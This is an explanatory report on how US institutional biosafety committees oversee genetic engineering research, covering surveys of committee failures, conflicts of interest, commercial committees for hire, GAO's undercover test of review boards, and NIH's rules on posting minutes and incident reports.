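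Other problems with the data could have made the committees look better than they were. The sample contained only institutions that had replied, and the databases had little information on grants from the defence and homeland security departments. Hammond found committees reviewing work on anthrax, monkeypox and other dangerous agents for which he could find no federal grant.

Hammond wanted Congress to cut the number of laboratories working on potential biological weapons agents, halt the construction of new ones and take the committees away from NIH, so he had a reason to read thin records as a sign of neglect. That does not make his counts wrong, and some of the gaps were real. After one of his complaints, the Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, admitted that its committee had not properly reviewed nine projects. At the University of Iowa, according to committee minutes that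 Hammond obtained, researchers had genetically engineered the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a serious infectious disease, without permission. Some of their experiments made it resistant to antibiotics.

Margaret Race, an ecologist at the SETI Institute who had studied how the public takes part in decisions about high-containment laboratories, helped Hammond prepare the tables. CISAC's *Institutional Biosafety Committees* (2008), the summary of a talk at Stanford University, gives her own conclusions. Drawing on four or five years of survey data from hundreds of institutions, she found "serious ongoing problems" and called for the system to be improved or replaced immediately. Because she had worked on Hammond's data, her findings do not independently confirm his.

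### Later surveys and the recovery at Virginia Tech

Better support comes from a separate group of researchers' surveys of hundreds of committees in 2002, 2007 and 2010. Undark reports that many of the committees that replied failed to train their members, and many approved some research through quick reviews without the full committee. Both practices broke NIH's rules. In 2010, nearly 30 institutions said they had no formal process to ensure that relevant experiments reached the committee.

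Undark gives no response rates for these surveys, so the 30 institutions cannot be expressed as a share of all committees. It is also unclear whether the committees that replied were better or worse than the rest. But the institutions were reporting their own failings and had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. The 2010 result also fits the doubts that committee chairs expressed to GAO 23 years earlier. If an institution has no process for finding relevant research, its committee sees only what scientists decide to submit.

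The quick reviews are harder to judge, because the draft NIH Biosafety Policy would allow review by a single member, which would permit some of what these committees were already doing. But the draft relies on the full committee being told of each approval, and AlphaVax and North Carolina State had no functioning committee.

A failing committee can recover, as Virginia Tech's did. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, joined the university's committee in 2007. Soon afterwards, NIH found that the committee was not working properly and made its members re-evaluate all the relevant research on campus. Adelman told Undark that the university's researchers had been used to "minimal review, rubber-stamping".

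He later became the committee's chair. He and the biosafety staff read applications of 50 to 100 pages each and assigned them to members who knew the field. If nobody at Virginia Tech had worked with the pathogen or method, he sent the application to an expert at another institution. At its meetings the committee discussed the researcher's experience, the laboratory and the staff's training to decide whether that researcher could do the experiment safely.

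The work was gruelling and put Adelman in an awkward position. He was seeking tenure, which depended on the approval of senior colleagues, while telling some senior researchers that their plans were not good enough. Some of these conversations became confrontational. Afterwards he was convinced that committees can be effective if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university, though the recovery began only when NIH stepped in. He was describing a recovery he had helped to run, but he was also candid about how poor the earlier reviews had been.

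### Evidence since 2020

More recent evidence is limited. Late in 2021, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York City area for minutes and for permission to attend a meeting. Four eventually provided both, including Rockefeller, which had produced few minutes in 2004. Undark's reporter observed three meetings at other institutions and found the discussions brisk and wide-ranging. At NYU Langone Health, members considered whether a laboratory had suitable precautions for a strain of the COVID-19 virus that scientists had adapted to infect mice. At Columbia University, a laboratory wanted to study both the SARS and MERS coronaviruses, and a community member with clinical research experience questioned whether its procedures would keep the two from mixing.

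A committee that only collects votes by email may lose the kind of discussion held at Columbia, in which one member's question can prompt the others to reconsider the plan. But three meetings cannot represent the whole system, and these three committees had agreed to let a reporter watch. The system had also changed since the earlier surveys. GAO wrote to 312 committees in 1987, most of them at public institutions. By 2022, three companies alone were running more than 1,000 committees for paying clients.

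The Wuhan Institute of Virology in China received NIH money through an American non-profit organisation, and NIH requires foreign recipients, like domestic ones, to have a biosafety committee. Grant proposals mentioned a committee there, and a 2014 biography on an NIH website described one of the institute's scientists as its longtime chair. But Undark could not establish what the committee did or whether it had ever met. NIH's list of active committees did not include it, and an NIH spokesperson did not answer when asked whether it had been registered in the past.

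A larger survey in 2024, *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, assessed what biosafety professionals and committee contacts knew about the safety and security of dual-use research, which is done for good ends but could also be used to cause serious harm. Of the 1,096 people who received the questionnaire, 541 replied. The respondents were individuals, many of them reached through a professional association, so the survey cannot replace GAO's count of committees and their meetings.

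Outsiders can now check some of this activity without sending a request. George Mason University, for example, citing recent changes to NIH's rules, posts the approved minutes of every committee meeting held since 1 June 2025. Its web page lists minutes for each month from January to May 2026. With enough records like these, a researcher could repeat Hammond's comparison without depending on which institutions chose to reply. The minutes would still have to describe each project clearly enough to match it to a grant. They would include an experiment that nobody submitted for review only if the committee later found out about it, as the one at Iowa did.

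## Reviewers chosen or paid by those they review

A committee that meets every month and sees every relevant experiment can still approve one it should have stopped if its members have reasons to please the people proposing it. A reviewer is independent when nobody with a stake in the research can reward or punish them for their decision. Few institutional biosafety committees meet that standard. Most members judge the work of colleagues, their employer earns money from that work, and NIH, which oversees the committees, pays for much of it.

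### Colleagues judging colleagues

Committees need to know the scientists and laboratories they judge, but participants at NIH's 2001 conference warned that this knowledge could bias them, for example when untenured faculty review the projects of senior colleagues. A few years later, Zach Adelman was reviewing senior colleagues' projects at Virginia Tech while untenured.

NIH's draft policy would extend the current ban, which covers members' own projects and direct financial interests, to "any other conflict of interest", without defining the phrase. A junior scientist who needs a department head's support for promotion arguably has such a conflict, but a small university that excluded everyone in this position might run out of experts. The draft would also let members who stand aside count towards the quorum. If a committee of five set its quorum at three and one of the three stood aside,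 two people could approve the project.

Researchers may also attend the meetings where their own projects are reviewed. In 1987, GAO asked committee chairs how often this happened. Chairs of 71 percent of company committees and 20 percent of public-sector committees answered "all or most of the time." Members can question a researcher who attends, but they may find it harder to be blunt.

Some participants in 2001 suggested the more drastic remedy of taking the vote away from the institution's own members. At Vical, a company testing gene therapies, outsiders already outnumbered employees on the committee, and no managers sat on it. The conference summary takes the milder view that a well-constituted committee can balance familiarity with independence. Adelman sometimes sent applications to experts at other institutions, which also helps, although he did it for their expertise rather than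 to avoid bias.

### The institution's money and NIH's

Richard Ebright's charge of a "built-in" conflict concerns the institution more than the individual committee members. He told Undark that the system gives full responsibility for evaluating research to "the institution that will perform" it. He called lax oversight "the expected, indeed the intended, result" of a programme he considers voluntary, unmonitored and unenforced. Ebright wants binding rules and an independent federal agency to enforce them. He objects to the system's structure even though he says his own committee at Rutgers functions well.

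The institution also pays for the review. Research brings in grants, but Gillum and Vogel (2022) point out that scientists cannot include biosafety staff in the project costs covered by federal grants, so institutions have to fund those jobs separately. The jobs often pay poorly and have high turnover. A white paper based on surveys, interviews and workshops, *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), describes American biosafety practice as "highly dependent on institutional resources and expertise". An institution that wanted an easy review could therefore get one by leaving its committee short of staff, without having to overrule it.

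Barbara Johnson, a biosafety consultant and former federal employee, thinks the incentives work the other way. She told Undark that it "does not behoove" an institution to be complacent about a weak committee, because there are too many ways for that to lead to trouble. In her experience, weak programmes are rare. Her argument is convincing for problems that hurt the institution itself, such as an infected employee or a suspended grant. It is less convincing for an infection that spreads beyond the campus, because most of the harm would fall on other people, who might never trace it to a laboratory. Utah State's committee did not meet for years, even though the university had the same reasons to avoid trouble.

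David Clem raised NIH's own conflict of interest in Cambridge in 1976. David Gillum, a past president of the biosafety professionals' association, told Undark that many in his field would agree that maybe NIH "shouldn't be self-policing". NIH says it is well suited to oversee the committees because it already reviews biomedical research in detail. Jessica Tucker, then acting deputy director of NIH's Office of Science Policy, said that the agency's mission was to fund research responsibly, and that oversight was the "responsible" part. She also described the committees as part of a larger system. For some dangerous pathogens and toxins, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture enforce legal requirements that include background checks on staff.

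This answer shows that NIH is competent to oversee the research, but Clem worried that a funder might not act against work it had chosen to support. An agency also does not have to fund research to understand it. The FDA, which is mainly a regulator, judges gene therapy trials. But a new regulator would probably have to recruit many of its experts from laboratories that NIH funds, so separating oversight from funding would reduce the conflict of interest without removing it.

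### Unaffiliated members

NIH's main safeguard against the institution's self-interest is the requirement for two unaffiliated members. Under its fairly strict 2009 guidance, a visiting professor counts as affiliated even if someone else pays their salary, and the institution should be able to justify its choice if anyone questions a member's independence. But the institution still chooses these members, and neither the Guidelines nor the draft policy reserves the seats for non-scientists.

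In 1987 GAO found that unaffiliated members came mostly from genetic engineering, the background that chairs considered least useful for the role. Chairs most wanted people from public health, but only about a quarter of committees had an unaffiliated member with that background. Undark found in 2022 that community members were still often scientists or biosafety experts. For example, a roster from Middle Tennessee State University (2024) lists six of its own biologists and two unaffiliated members, one from the medical school and the other from the cancer centre of Vanderbilt University, a large medical research institution nearby.

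Terry Kwan, a community member of the committees at Harvard and the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, told the 2001 conference that institutions should appoint lay people because they challenge scientists' shared assumptions and make everyone else speak plainly. Other participants thought a local resident would be more likely to ask whether the fire department knew how to handle an emergency at the laboratory. But lay members can't question what they don't understand, and in 1987 only 26 percent of public-sector committees and 36 percent of company committees required researchers to write applications that non-technical members could follow.

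Outside scientists can also ask technical questions that a schoolteacher, for example, might not think of. Columbia's community member asked whether a laboratory could keep two coronaviruses apart. An outside scientist does not depend on the institution for a salary but may share its scientists' wish to see research go ahead. Participants in 2001 advised against giving all the outside seats to scientists, and regarded two seats as a minimum.

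GAO also asked chairs whether various statements about these members were true of their own committee.

| Statement about unaffiliated members | Public-sector chairs who agreed | Private-sector chairs who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| They mention the community's concerns | 72% | 82% |
| They suggest worthwhile improvements to the review | 67% | 81% |
| They promote impartial review of colleagues' proposals | 65% | 82% |
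| They sometimes raise scientific issues that others would have missed | 42% | 63% |
| They have contributed very little | 44% | 32% |
| They threaten the security of proprietary information | 4% | 24% |

About three-quarters of all the chairs said they would keep the seats for unaffiliated members even if NIH stopped requiring them, which is more support than one might expect for members NIH had imposed. But some of the praise may have been politeness, because at least 11 percent of the public-sector chairs must have agreed both that these members suggested worthwhile improvements and that they contributed very little. The survey also could not show whether an unaffiliated member had ever changed a decision. Two members can ask awkward questions, but they cannot outvote the rest of a committee of five or more.

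### Committees for hire

A company runs a commercial committee for an institution that pays it a fee. In 2001, about 450 committees of all kinds were registered with NIH. The Western Institutional Review Board, a company that already reviewed the ethics of clinical trials, had recently begun to offer biosafety reviews. By 2019, the number of registered committees was well over 1,000, according to WCG (2019), which sells such reviews. In 2022, Undark reported that three companies together ran more than 1,000 committees.

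Clinical trials drove much of this growth. Gene therapies and some vaccines contain engineered genetic material, and NIH requires every trial site covered by its Guidelines, even a small clinic, to have its own registered committee. WCG argued that clinics and hospitals often lack the expertise to run one and even large academic centres struggle to find the time. The trade journal Clinical Researcher (2022) likewise called the service especially important for sites without that expertise.

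At the 2001 conference, Cynthia Dunn of Western described the company's model, in which many sites shared the same core experts and each site added at least two local members. A representative of the site attended without a vote, and the committee reported to an official there. NIH's rules for outside committees still fit this arrangement. Besides local members, they require evidence that the committee knows the site's laboratories, training and procedures. Someone at the site must also have the authority to carry out the committee's instructions. Sabai's *IBC Site Contact Responsibilities* (2026) gives this job to a non-voting "site contact".

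Undark's interviews from 2021 and 2022 describe two companies in the business. Chris Jenkins founded Clinical Biosafety Services in 2017 with one client, and by late 2021 it had 37 full-time employees and more than 500 committees. Clients paid the company about $6,000 a year, and the members it recruited received about $150 per meeting. At a larger competitor, Advarra, a core group of experts served on hundreds of committees, and the company kept a network of community members in every major American city who could join at short notice. Advarra aimed to review proposals within six business days.

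Jenkins's company had more than 13 committees for every employee. The workload can be lighter than that ratio suggests, because a committee at a clinic may oversee only one or two trials of a product that its experts have already reviewed elsewhere. Sharing experts gives small sites access to knowledge they could not afford alone, but if an expert misjudges a product, hundreds of committees can repeat the mistake.

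These prices and totals are several years old. The draft policy would make a new count easier, because each institution would have to tell NIH whether an outside organisation runs its committee.

### The case that paid reviewers are lenient

Outside experts have no reason to fear a senior professor at the client's institution. Dunn argued that Western's committees minimised conflicts of interest because most of their members had no tie to the site. But the company itself depends on the client. The argument that this makes its reviews lenient, which also comes up when AI developers pay evaluators, needs five premises:

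1. The client chooses the company and can replace it.
2. The client cares more about quick approval than about a strict review.
3. Clients can tell which companies are strict, and avoid them.
4. The company passes this pressure on to the committee members.
5. The members give in, and approve research that they would otherwise have stopped or changed.

Clients choose their reviewers, and sometimes the company whose product is on trial helps them choose. Steven Kradjian of Vical told the 2001 conference that when a trial site had no committee, his company often helped by finding a commercial provider.

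Clients' preferences are less clear. Advarra's six-day target suggests that they value speed, but a fast review can still be strict, and Johnson's point applies to clinics too, since they don't want their nurses to be infected. Clients can tell when a company is slow or refuses a proposal, but they would have much more trouble recognising a careless approval, because most of the research is low-risk and will probably go well anyway. The critics in Undark therefore worry that a company known for rejecting proposals would lose business.

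Daniel Eisenman, who ran Advarra's biosafety services, denied that the pressure affects committee members. "Compensation is not affected based on the committee decision," he told Undark. Fixed pay means members are not rewarded for each approval. But the company still has an interest in keeping the client, and it could stop inviting an expert who caused too much trouble. There is no evidence that Advarra or its competitors do this.

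Eisenman added that any pressure to rubber-stamp proposals would hurt Advarra's reputation and make its reviews less valuable. A company with hundreds of clients has more to lose from a scandal than from one dissatisfied clinic, but that risk restrains it only if someone is likely to discover a bad review.

Gillum instead wondered whether commercial committees truly represent the institution and its community. He said companies had asked him to serve as a community member despite his prominence as a biosafety expert. He still believed the committees met NIH's requirements. The draft policy would leave these incentives largely unchanged because it does not address fees.

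### The undercover test of 2009

Nobody seems to have tested whether members of commercial biosafety committees give in. The nearest experiment involved institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in medical research. Congress wanted to know whether private boards examined proposals properly, and GAO, by then the Government Accountability Office, investigated from January 2008 to March 2009. Kutz (2009) described the results to a House subcommittee in *Human Subjects Research*.

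The investigators invented a medical device company whose office was a mailbox. Its product was Adhesiabloc, a gel for women recovering from surgery, which matched several of the FDA's examples of high-risk devices. According to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, the investigators based the gel on a real product that the FDA had withdrawn from the market. They wrote a deliberately vague plan for a human trial, forged a medical licence and a CV for the lead researcher, and sent the plan to three private boards. All three were for-profit businesses, according to *Sting Operation Exposes Gaps in Oversight of Human Experiments* (2012), a reposted news report.

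Coast IRB, a company in Colorado, approved the trial by seven votes to none. It asked for only minor changes, chiefly a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand. The investigators had told Coast that the FDA had already cleared the gel for sale. Coast did not check, although a search of the FDA's online database would have found no such clearance. In its minutes, the board described the gel as "probably very safe" and recorded that no risk assessment was required. The plan mentioned animal studies, which the board had not seen and which did not exist.

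The other two boards asked so many questions that the investigators gave up. One wanted the results of the animal studies. Its manager worried about infection and sepsis, and an employee called the plan "junk". The other asked for the diagram on which the surgeon would record incisions, and voted unanimously to reject the proposal, which one member called the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". But none of the three boards questioned the forged licence or the CV.

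The FDA later found that Coast had broken several rules and had not carried out the robust review that an approval requires, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. The damage to Coast supports Eisenman's point that a bad review can ruin a reviewer's reputation. But federal investigators had to use forged documents to expose this one, and Coast had already approved trials for major drug companies.

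The test is weak evidence that payment causes leniency. Two of the three boards refused to approve the plan, although they also sold reviews. GAO did not send the plan to any university board, so we can't know whether an unpaid reviewer would have done better. Haste may not be limited to commercial boards, since Kutz cited earlier federal reports of it, including a 1996 finding that some boards spent only one or two minutes on a review, and most boards have historically belonged to academic institutions. GAO also picked boards that required little initial paperwork, which may have made approval more likely. Coast's worst error was believing a false document, and a board with no commercial interest could have made the same error.

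The result is more worrying for a system in which applicants choose their reviewer, because an applicant needs only one approval. Representative Bart Stupak, quoted in BioWorld, said that Congress had wanted to know whether researchers were "IRB shopping", or picking boards for speed and low cost. If each board has a 10 percent chance of approving a dangerous plan and the boards judge independently, an applicant who tries five has a 41 percent chance of getting at least one approval. Shopping for a biosafety committee is probably harder, since an institution has to register its committee with NIH and often pays by the year. But a company that runs trials at many sites, like Vical, could learn which providers are easiest to satisfy.

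GAO also set up a fake review board, with no medical expertise and only a mailbox for an address, to see whether it could attract customers. It advertised the board online and in newspapers with the slogan "Fast Approval!" One real company was prepared to trust the board with its patients' safety, and sent in the plan for a trial involving invasive surgery because it hoped to add a clinic to the trial. Five other companies made enquiries. GAO could not tell how many had seen the advertisements and stayed away.

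The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, registered the fake board without any human contact. It then approved the fake device company's "assurance", a written promise to follow the rules. Researchers need an approved assurance before they can receive federal money. Three employees handled about 300 registrations and 300 assurances a month, and officials said the department did not check whether the information was true. They told GAO that assurances were not a meaningful protection against manipulation, and that closer checks would not be worthwhile even with more resources. They expected to catch false statements when an applicant sought funding. But one of the boards that refused the trial said the assurance number on the fake company's website had made the company seem more credible.

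In its draft policy, NIH proposes a similar assurance for biosafety, which it would approve for up to four years. Where possible, institutions would have to supply links to their committee's roster, minutes and procedures, so NIH staff would have more to check than the officials who approved a company with only a mailbox.

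## What the public can see

The web links in that proposed assurance would help the public as well as NIH staff. Someone who lives near a laboratory could follow them to read what the committee had decided. Since June 2025, NIH has expected institutions to post their committees' minutes online, so much of this is already possible.

A committee can be open in several ways, some of which require more work from outsiders. If an institution releases minutes only on request, an outsider has to know that the committee exists, ask for the minutes and wait. If it publishes them by default, anyone can read them. An open meeting lets visitors hear the discussion, including questions that the minutes leave out. But public minutes can contain too little information to judge a decision. In 2006, according to Hammond, the University of Hawaii's minutes listed projects by number and indicated that the committee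 had approved them, but did not describe their content.

### The surveys of 2004 and 2006

Until 2025, NIH required an institution to share its committee's minutes only if a member of the public asked for them. Because NIH did not collect the minutes itself, much of what we know about whether institutions complied comes from two surveys by Edward Hammond's Sunshine Project.

Sources disagree about the size of the 2004 survey. Undark reports 390 letters, while *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*, an October 2004 article in the UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper, reports 439 committees. Hammond may have added institutions after the first round of faxes, but neither source explains the difference. The 2006 figures come from Hammond's testimony to Congress and from the Sunshine Project (2006), which announced the second survey that March.

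| | 2004 survey | 2006 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Committees asked | 390 or 439, depending on the source | 436 of the 444 registered with NIH, by 20 March |
| Records requested | Minutes of the last two meetings | Minutes from the last three years |
| What Hammond graded | How far each committee allowed public oversight | The content of minutes from 100 institutions that replied and had laboratories at BSL-3 or above |
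| Main result | Fewer than 5 percent of committees were "adequate" | 27 percent routinely named the organisms, and 12 percent the host and vector |

In 2004 most universities answered Hammond, though often only after a reminder. According to Field, 82 percent of public universities and 79 percent of private ones eventually replied, compared with 45 percent of biotechnology companies. But some replies did not include minutes. Washington University in St. Louis offered to let Hammond read them on site but would not give him copies. The University of Hawaii's biosafety officer sent minutes of two meetings, then admitted writing them from memory for the survey. After a third request, a research administrator at Pennsylvania State University's medical centre asked Hammond which NIH Guidelines he meant.

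Hammond graded fewer than 5 percent of the 439 committees, at most 21, as "adequate", although two-thirds of the public universities had sent minutes that showed some review. The Guardian's short report does not explain what a committee had to do to be "adequate", so his counts of replies are better evidence than his grades.

In the 2006 survey, 88 percent of the institutions did not routinely give the host and vector in their records, although NIH had told committees to record both, along with each project's organisms. These details largely determine how much containment an experiment needs. For example, a gene from a dangerous virus may pose little risk inside a weakened laboratory bacterium but much more inside a virus that infects people. Without these details, a reader cannot tell whether the committee chose the right biosafety level.

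When a committee did record the details, an outsider could sometimes find a mistake. Hammond read the minutes from the University of Wisconsin at Madison and found that researchers had handled DNA copies of the entire Ebola virus at BSL-3 in 2005 and 2006. He said the Guidelines required BSL-4 because nobody had made the copies permanently incapable of producing live virus. The committee had approved the work, and NIH, which funded it, had not noticed.

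Requesters had little leverage over companies, because a company that had registered with NIH voluntarily could end its duty to release minutes by withdrawing. In November 2006 Hammond complained to NIH about 40 private-sector committees that had refused to release minutes. By the following September, eight companies had supplied at least some. Another 17 had withdrawn or deactivated their NIH registration and supplied none.

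State open records laws sometimes worked better. Texas A&M University first answered Hammond's request for its accident records with a single page. Several months later, after the district attorney who enforces the state's public information law became involved, the university had found about 3,000 pages. But many private laboratories are not subject to any open records law, so people seeking their records could only complain to NIH.

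### Undark's requests in New York

In mid-October 2021, Undark asked eight New York institutions for their biosafety committees' minutes. At Albert Einstein College of Medicine, the committee's public email address accepted messages only from approved senders or people inside the institution. After six weeks and repeated reminders, no institution had sent any minutes, and the first set took nearly two months to arrive. Four institutions eventually supplied theirs. Weill Cornell Medicine said after almost five months that its minutes were ready, and SUNY Downstate's committee never replied.

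The policy on public requests for minutes at New York Medical College (2021), one of the four, is dated 16 December, about two months after Undark first wrote, and it replaced no earlier policy. The college may therefore have had no written procedure for a duty that was at least 17 years old, and Undark's request probably prompted it to write one.

Eight institutions in one region are too few to establish a national rate, and Undark got minutes faster from three universities outside that region, Vanderbilt, Georgia State and North Carolina at Chapel Hill. An office with nothing to hide may also answer slowly because it is understaffed. But minutes that arrive after two months are of little use to someone who wants to object to an experiment before it starts.

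NIH encourages institutions to open their meetings to the public when they can do so without exposing private or proprietary information, but does not require it. Columbia's spokesperson at first refused to let a reporter from Undark attend. NYU Langone required the reporter to watch from a conference room in midtown Manhattan with a press officer, an administrator and a member of the legal office, although the committee was meeting online. The hospital said members of the public would also have to come in person.

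Few people seem to attend the meetings that are open to the public. Rosalind Franklin University's *Minutes for the Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting* (2025) record that nobody from the public asked to attend on 8 July. The university recorded the same for two meetings in September and one in November. All four took place online at 1 p.m. on a Tuesday, when most people are at work. Zach Adelman, who helped to rebuild Virginia Tech's committee, told Undark he doubted that NIH's hopes for public participation had been "fulfilled anywhere".

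### The posting rule of June 2025

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), notice NOT-OD-25-082, requires each institution to post the minutes of every committee meeting held on or after 1 June 2025 on its own website. It must post them as soon as the committee has approved them and it has made any permitted redactions, and keep them online for at least five years. People still have to request minutes from earlier meetings.

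NIH also began publishing every committee's roster, including members' names and roles, and contact details for the people in charge. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2025), a conservative news outlet, found that NIH's list still named only the institutions on 27 May. It also reported that Hammond had complained to NIH that February that the University of Southern California was not answering requests for minutes while it planned experiments with airborne H5N1 bird flu.

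Committees can still post minutes late, because they commonly approve the minutes of one meeting at the next. A committee that meets every three months may therefore publish a decision three months after making it. The researcher can start once the committee has approved the project, without waiting for the minutes to be published.

NIH lets institutions redact trade secrets and other confidential business information, members' home addresses and telephone numbers, and specific details that would directly compromise institutional or national security. Institutions may not redact information that is widely available elsewhere, such as the names of committee members and lead researchers, the agents in use, or grant numbers. NIH's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes Template and Points to Consider* (2025) applies this limit even to select agents, the pathogens and toxins that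 federal law controls most tightly. In 2005 the Medical College of Georgia was using numbers to hide its researchers' identities, which these terms would prohibit.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many institutions comply with the posting rule, or of how much they redact. The nearest evidence comes from WCG, a commercial provider. In December 2025 NIH began to require every committee's registration to include the web address of its minutes. WCG had been posting its clients' minutes on its own site, but NIH told the company that this did not count. Doyle (2026), in *Public Posting of IBC Meeting Minutes on an Institutional Website*, asked the clients to supply addresses on their own websites and acknowledged that many might need time to arrange this. More than seven months after the posting rule took effect, an unknown number of WCG's clients were not complying as NIH intended,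 even though their minutes were online.

Individual websites show that some institutions comply. University of Florida's *2025 Meeting Minutes* (2025) has links for two meetings a month from June to December. Columbia University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee Minutes* (2026) list the members who attended. University of Portland's *Committee Meeting Schedule and Minutes*, which covers the 2025–26 academic year, instead offers minutes by email request, though the university may post them elsewhere. These examples cannot replace a count, because institutions that post their minutes are much easier to find than those that do not. NIH could do the count using the addresses it now collects.

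Measuring redaction would be harder. In *How to Comply with the New NIH Transparency Rules for r/sNA Research*, BRANY, another commercial provider, advises institutions to use NIH's template and leave confidential details out of the minutes from the start. NIH gives similar advice because it thinks most institutions can document their reviews without recording such details. The advice is sensible, but minutes written this way have no blacked-out lines, so readers cannot tell what the writer left out.

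### What one entry can tell a reader

NIH's template includes a sample entry for a project with canine adenovirus type 2, a dog virus that scientists use to carry genes into nerve cells. The researchers have deleted part of the virus so that it cannot multiply, and they plan to put it into the brains and noses of rodents. The virus will carry marker genes that make nerve cells easy to trace and genes for enzymes that rearrange DNA. The researchers will do the work and house the animals at BSL-2. The committee noticed that NIH's list of risk groups does not include the virus, and asked the biosafety officer to check with NIH whether BSL-2 was appropriate.

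If the committee follows the template, the rest of an entry gives the applicable section of the Guidelines, the main risks and precautions, the staff's training, and the number of votes for and against.

An expert could judge a good deal from this entry. It identifies the virus and explains why it should be harmless, so a virologist could dispute the reasoning. The work involves injecting animals' brains, so a reader could check whether the committee had considered needle injuries. The question about risk groups is also a good sign, because it suggests that somebody compared the application with NIH's list.

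But the reader has to trust the committee on other matters. The entry records that the researchers deleted part of the virus, but not whether anyone tested the finished stock for virus that had regained the ability to multiply. The reader also cannot tell whether the laboratory's safety cabinet works, or whether the application described the experiment accurately. The posting rule does not cover the applications, which are far longer than any entry in the minutes.

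The entry also would not show who asked the question about risk groups. NIH does not expect minutes to attribute remarks to individuals, which probably helps members speak freely in front of senior colleagues. As a result, a reader can see that an unaffiliated member attended, but not whether that person spoke. In a split vote, the totals do not show how the unaffiliated members voted.

NIH wrote this entry as an illustration, and real ones may be shorter. The agency does not prescribe a level of detail and expects it to vary with the project's complexity and risk. A reader can't tell from a two-line entry whether the members discussed the project for a minute or for half an hour.

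Even basic details can help someone compare records. An 11 May entry in *Institutional Biosafety Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026), posted by the Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, gives the lead researcher's name and the title of the project, a study of how the tuberculosis bacterium causes disease and persists. It also cites the section of the Guidelines on engineering agents from risk group 3. From these details, a reader could probably find a matching federal grant, if there is one, in a few minutes. Hammond could not do this for many of the records he collected in 2006.

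### The costs of publishing

Openness can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Activist groups oppose some genetic engineering, and Undark cites reports of harassment and threats against virologists during the Covid-19 pandemic. Details such as a laboratory's location could help a thief. Rebecca Moritz, the biosafety director at Colorado State University, told Undark that she was "all for transparency" as long as it did not endanger intellectual property, security or a researcher's personal safety. She wanted institutions to explain their research and precautions to the public without waiting to be asked. But she said some institutions were much more averse to risk and "would prefer just no one to know what they're doing".

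Hammond, who had filed more than 1,000 requests for such records, answered the security objection. He told Congress that institutions could protect dangerous agents by removing room numbers and details of security systems, and that many records contained neither. In his view, public institutions often redacted far more than they needed to. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California took nearly 17 months to answer one request. Its minutes showed that the laboratory had had problems with equipment and with handling potential biological weapons agents, but they were too heavily redacted for Hammond to learn what the problems were. In its 2004 report, the Sunshine Project also called the University of California "heavy-handed and inconsistent" in removing information that might be proprietary. If offices of the same university disagree about what is confidential, some are probably removing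 too much or too little.

Hammond's argument is convincing on physical security, and NIH's current redaction rules are close to what he proposed, but his argument does not address harassment. Removing a room number does not protect a virologist from harassment if their name is at the top of the entry, and NIH forbids institutions to remove the name. NIH reasons that lead researchers already appear in grant databases and scientific papers. That is fair for them, but a schoolteacher who sits on the committee as an unaffiliated member may have had no public connection with the research until NIH posted the roster. If threats make such people harder to recruit, publishing their names could weaken the committee's review.

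It is hard for an outsider to judge whether a redaction protects a trade secret, because usually only the company knows whether the missing line was valuable. A regulator could read the full version and decide. Under the posting rule, the institution decides for itself, and a reader who suspects that it removed too much can only complain to NIH.

### Incident reports in the draft policy

In its draft policy of August 2026, NIH proposed further rules on what committees publish. Committees would have to use NIH's template for minutes, which is now optional, and approve the minutes no later than their next meeting. The minutes would also include approvals made by a single member. NIH would still encourage open meetings but not require them, and it would add national security to the accepted reasons for closing one.

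The larger change is to how accidents are reported. Committees already have to record their discussions of incidents in the minutes, but the entries can be very brief. In the template's example, a worker was injured by a needle used on an infected mouse, and NIH replied that it needed no further information. Under the draft, institutions would post a full report of every incident that their committee has to review, including lower-risk ones such as a mouse bite at BSL-2. If the incident was serious enough to report to NIH, they would also have to post NIH's final response, so readers could judge how the agency had handled it. The deadline for posting would be 30 days after that response, but the draft sets no deadline for the response itself, requiring only that NIH reply "in a timely manner". NIH would also publish an annual summary of incidents.

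Hammond's experience suggests why a common rule would be fairer than letting each institution choose whether to publish. He compiled a list of accidents from minutes and other records, including a New Mexico researcher's jab with a needle carrying anthrax and a possible exposure in Texas to a genetically engineered cross between bird flu and human flu. He warned Congress that most of the institutions on the list had been relatively open, which made them look worse than others that had kept quiet. If every institution had to publish, being open would do less harm to each one's reputation.

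The public can see accident reports only if laboratories record their accidents. Two Texas institutions with BSL-3 laboratories told Hammond that they had no record of any possible exposure to an agent from risk group 2 or higher in seven years. He did not find this credible and suspected that such institutions were either failing to record incidents or withholding the records. A duty to publish reports could make the problem worse, because workers who expect the university to post their mistakes online have another reason not to report them.

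NIH seems to have anticipated this difficulty. The draft would create a national centre where institutions could confidentially report near misses and procedural problems. The centre would remove details that identified people or institutions. NIH could not use the reports to penalise anyone unless the incident had infected a worker or released something into the environment. Residents could therefore read about accidents at a nearby laboratory, but could not learn from the centre's data which laboratories had had near misses.

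## Why committees reach different answers

Now that institutions post their committees' minutes, an outsider can compare what two committees required for similar work. The requirements should differ when the risk differs, for example because one site has poor ventilation or inexperienced staff, or because one procedure makes a spray, but not merely because the committees judge the same experiment differently under the same conditions.

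Local review is meant to produce different answers where the risks differ. In the white paper *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, Gillum and Vogel argue that a policy cannot fully specify biological risk, because the risk depends on the methods, the building and the people as well as the organism. Central reviewers work from standard categories and lose some of that detail.

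Most of the evidence that committees differ cannot show why they differ. In GAO's 1987 survey, 36 percent of company committees and 19 percent of public-sector committees had required more containment than the NIH Guidelines did. The survey did not compare committees' decisions on the same experiment, so the stricter committees may have had riskier experiments or weaker laboratories, or they may just have been more cautious.

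A better test would give several committees the same protocol, with the same description of the laboratory and staff. Nobody seems to have published such a test of biosafety committees. GAO ran a similar test on medical research boards, sending three of them the same paperwork for a fake surgical gel. One approved it and two did not. This shows that boards can disagree about identical paperwork, but three boards are too few to estimate how often they do.

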